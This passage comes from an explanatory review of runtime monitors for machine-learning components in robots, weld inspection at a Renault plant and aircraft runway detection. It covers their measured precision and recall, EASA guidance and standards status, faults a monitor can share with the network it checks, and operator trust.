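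A second test used 1,248 rollouts of two tasks, in which the robot put a carrot on a plate or a spoon on a towel. Vision raised the AUROC by 0.0035 (95% confidence interval 0.0007 to 0.0062). The gain is probably real for these tasks, but it is far below the 0.02 that Li and colleagues had set in advance as practically useful. Vision improved the predictions for the spoon task and made those for the carrot task slightly worse.

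Cameras may be more useful for monitoring than this suggests. The policy chooses its actions from camera images, so a record of those actions already contains some visual information. A better visual score might add more.

Unfamiliar images can be misleading too. In a small test with the 20 chair rollouts, a similar image score separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.94. When Li and colleagues covered the central quarter of each test image with a black rectangle, the images became much less familiar and the AUROC fell to 0.33, worse than guessing.

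None of these audits measured whether an alarm came early enough to prevent a failure, because the recordings mark how each rollout ended but not when it went wrong. That moment can be hard to define. In the development data for the vision test, Li and colleagues found 14 rollouts in which the robot seemed to lose its grip on an object but later succeeded. An alarm at that point would count as false, even though an observer might have wanted one.

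## 2023 to 2026: monitors in factories, aircraft and safety standards

At a Renault plant that makes rear axles, robots weld the parts and an inspector checks photographs of every weld on a screen. The inspector marks each weld as compliant, not compliant or unknown, and unknown welds get a closer technical examination. Almost all the welds are good, so the inspector's attention is likely to lapse. Renault therefore started developing a machine-learning classifier to make a first assessment, and Kaakai and Raffi built a monitor for it.

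### Brightness and blur rules for weld images

Kaakai and Raffi worked out with Renault that brightness and blur affected the classifier most. In tests with altered images, they measured how its F1 score changed with brightness. The score dropped sharply outside a certain range, so the monitor flags any image whose brightness is outside it. They derived a limit for blur in the same way. Unlike an activation monitor, which flags whatever is unfamiliar, these rules flag only conditions known to harm this classifier.

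LNE, a French national laboratory for testing and certification, evaluated the rules on 11,000 randomly selected images. It counted an alarm as correct if the image was moderately or strongly degraded, and as false if the degradation was slight or absent.

| Degradation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Horizontal motion blur | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Too dark | 0.79 | 0.99 |
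| Too bright | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Kaakai and Raffi acknowledge that there were still too many false alarms. Precision in the factory would depend on how often images are degraded there, and the paper doesn't give the share of degraded images in the test. If half the test images were degraded, the rule for vertical blur flagged 42% of the good ones. At that rate, about 2% of the rule's alarms would be correct in a factory where one image in 100 is blurred.

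Like an out-of-distribution test, this test doesn't measure whether the monitor catches the network's wrong verdicts on welds. Kaakai and Raffi emphasise recall because missing a faulty weld is dangerous, but the recall in the table is for degraded images, not faulty welds.

### Monitoring the recent past and the near future

The brightness and blur rules check one image at a time. Kaakai and Raffi propose combining such present-time checks with one check on a window of the recent past and another on a forecast of the near future.

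Suppose a model's output should be about 10 and values from 8 to 12 are acceptable. A present-time check flags an output of 12.5. It accepts the sequence 10.2, 11.7, 8.4, 11.8, 8.3 because every value is within the limits, but a check on the recent past could flag the oscillation as a possible sign of failure. It also accepts 10.0, 10.6, 11.2, 11.8, but the next value will be 12.4 if the trend continues, so a forecast could raise the alarm one step early. In a weld plant, the same methods might reveal a flickering lamp or a lens that is slowly getting dirty.

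The added check on the past needs several readings to confirm an oscillation, which slows the reaction, and the added forecast can raise an alarm about a trend that would have reversed by itself. Kaakai and Raffi had tested only the present-time rules and were still developing the other two checks, so their results don't show whether adding them catches more errors or how many more false alarms it causes.

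*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* also combines different kinds of evidence. It connects SYSAI, a statistical analysis framework, to R2U2, which monitors temporal and probabilistic properties. The paper presents initial results for a neural network that tracks a centreline.

### Three monitors in series for landing

Dario and colleagues tested a complete chain of monitors for the runway-detection network described in the section on catching errors. The first monitor checks that the aircraft is on a normal approach, which means between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2° to 3.8°, within 4° of the centreline, and within limits on roll, pitch and yaw. An aircraft could get these figures from satellite navigation and motion sensors. The specification also requires clear daylight and good weather, but the dataset contained no weather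 information, so the monitor did not check this.

The second monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and amount of edges. It learned the usual range of each property from the training images and flags an image if any of the four falls outside its range. The third is a box monitor, which compares activations near the network's output with those recorded for correctly detected runways. The first two monitors run before the network, so the network doesn't need to process the images they reject.

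The table shows what each stage added on the 2,212 ordinary test images, calculated from the paper's rounded results.

| Stage | Newly rejected images | Share of these that were errors | Images still accepted | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 20.5% | 22% | 79.5% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 14.4% | 19% | 65.1% | 19.5% |
| Boxes | 5.9% | 39% | 59.2% | 17.7% |

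The network's error rate was only slightly higher outside the approach limits (22%) than inside them (20%). This is surprising because Dario and colleagues had removed every training image outside the limits, 36% of the original set. An engineer may still want this check because it is a fixed rule that people can verify and certify, and nobody has specified that the network should work beyond those limits.

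The second monitor did no better on these images than random rejection. Without it, the other two would have accepted 72% of images instead of 59%, with almost the same error rate. It is mainly useful for degraded images. Dario and colleagues recommend putting it before the box monitor because it can remove clearly abnormal images, leaving the box monitor to make finer distinctions among the rest.

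These results are for images judged one at a time. A real landing approach produces a long series of images, so the landing system could probably tolerate scattered rejections. Many rejections in a row would be more serious, because the system calculates the aircraft's position from the runway in the image.

### What safety guidance asks for

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, sets objectives for runtime monitoring in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). The paper covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A company seeking approval should design the system so that it can:

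- provide a level of confidence for each output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty;
- monitor whether inputs are within the operational design domain, in both their range and their distribution;
- monitor whether outputs are within specified performance limits;
- monitor whether confidence is within a specified level.

The first two landing monitors, one checking ranges and the other distributions, closely match the objective for inputs. The objective for outputs is harder to meet without ground truth. None of these objectives sets a minimum recall or a maximum rate of false alarms, so a company could meet them with a monitor that performs poorly, unless the wider safety assessment requires more.

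EASA also wants operators and developers to have records of what the monitors found. The records should let them determine the nature, time and severity of each deviation, reconstruct the inputs and outputs around it, and follow trends over longer periods. Investigators should also be able to use the recorded data after an accident, so an airborne system needs memory that can survive a crash.

Most of the relevant aviation documents were still unfinished in late 2026.

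| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, third issue | Proposed in June 2026; comments closed in August |
| EASA's first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07 | Published in November 2025; replies to comments pending in September 2026 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983, industry standard for machine learning in aviation | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
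| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 |

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is using it as a basis for rules. According to EASA's consultation page, NPA 2025-07 proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

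The proposed third issue of the concept paper extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations in which the human user is only remotely present or not present at all (EASA, 2026). In such operations, the system could not hand control to someone on board when a monitor raises an alarm.

The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are jointly writing ED-324 / ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft and describes it as a process standard for developing and certifying aviation products that use AI. SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the planned publication date. The later date in the table comes from EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the responsible working group, which Kaakai co-chairs. The group does not plan to publish supporting information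 and use cases until June 2027.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers measures during a vehicle's operation as well as its development. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish before there is enough agreement for a full international standard.

### Faults shared by the monitor and the network

Kaakai and Raffi list five design principles that came out of a French research programme with large industrial companies. One is that a monitor should not share a dangerous failure mode with the network it checks, because a single cause could then make the network produce an error and prevent the monitor from detecting it.

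The box monitor for landing caught 20% of the network's errors on ordinary images. As Dario and colleagues added more noise, the network's error rate rose to 32%, 60% and 82%, while the share of errors that the boxes caught fell to 12%, 6% and 6%. The boxes read activations that the noise had already distorted. But when the researchers brightened the images instead, the boxes caught between 23% and 34% of errors, more than on ordinary images.

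Shared faults also mean that multiplying a network's overall error rate by a monitor's miss rate in good conditions can underestimate undetected errors. Suppose a network is wrong on 1% of images in clear weather, and its monitor misses 10% of those errors. In fog, which affects 2% of images, the network is wrong half the time and the monitor misses 80% of the errors. The network is then wrong on 1.98% of all images. Multiplying this by the clear-weather miss rate of 10% predicts undetected errors on about 0.2% of images. The true figure is about 0.9%, and most of those errors occur in fog.

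A monitor that doesn't read the network's activations avoids some shared faults. The second landing monitor rejected nearly every noisy image, whether or not the network had handled it correctly. This monitor still depends on the same camera as the network, so both could accept an old but normal-looking image if the camera kept sending it. The first landing monitor uses other sensors, but it can't tell whether the network has found the runway.

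Engineers also have to show that the monitor itself works. Ferreira and colleagues call simplicity a key characteristic of safety monitors because it helps make them highly reliable. A brightness rule is simple but covers only one cause of error. A second neural network may detect more kinds of error, but its developers then have to prove that this network is reliable too.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that an AI-based tool used by an aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such verification, the tool should go through a qualification process that matches the risk. This gives companies a reason to keep checks independent. A monitor that shares the tool's faults, or checks only some of its outputs, would hardly count as full and independent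 verification.

### Operators and field data

In the landing test, the network had correctly processed 76% of the images that the three monitors rejected. If each rejection produced a warning in the cockpit, pilots would soon learn that most warnings were false. A weld inspector could learn the same thing. Renault wanted the classifier to help with a job in which almost every weld is good, but a monitor with many false alarms would give the inspector more cases to check, almost all of them with nothing wrong.

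Inspectors may also trust the monitor too much. If unflagged verdicts are usually right, an inspector may stop checking them carefully, and will then probably not notice when the monitor misses an error. EASA warns that operators may trust an AI system's outputs too much or too little, and that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. Its concept paper calls for tests of whether users can oversee the system. Neither the weld study nor the landing study included such a test, so they provide no direct evidence of how people respond to the alarms.

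They also report no results from normal operation. LNE graded the weld monitor on selected images, and Dario and colleagues used only computer-generated landing images. The landing dataset also contained real footage, but they left it out because they had trained the network only on computer-generated images.

Field data on misses, the wrong answers a monitor accepts, is particularly hard to collect because someone has to check accepted answers as well as investigate alarms. This would be easier at Renault, where inspectors already examine every weld and could compare their verdicts with the classifier's. Nobody on an aircraft inspects each image in this way, although engineers could use recorded positions to work out afterwards where the runway should have been.

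The amount of data needed also grows as the network improves. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of errors, engineers must test it on about 300 independent errors, and it must catch them all. Collecting that many errors means checking about 300,000 welds if the classifier is wrong on one weld in 1,000, and about 30 million if it is wrong on one in 100,000.

The recordings that EASA wants could eventually provide some of this evidence. However, its guidance describes giving access to people entitled to use the data, and the recording objectives don't require companies to publish it. Operators and manufacturers may therefore learn how often their monitors fail, but outside researchers may be unable to check.
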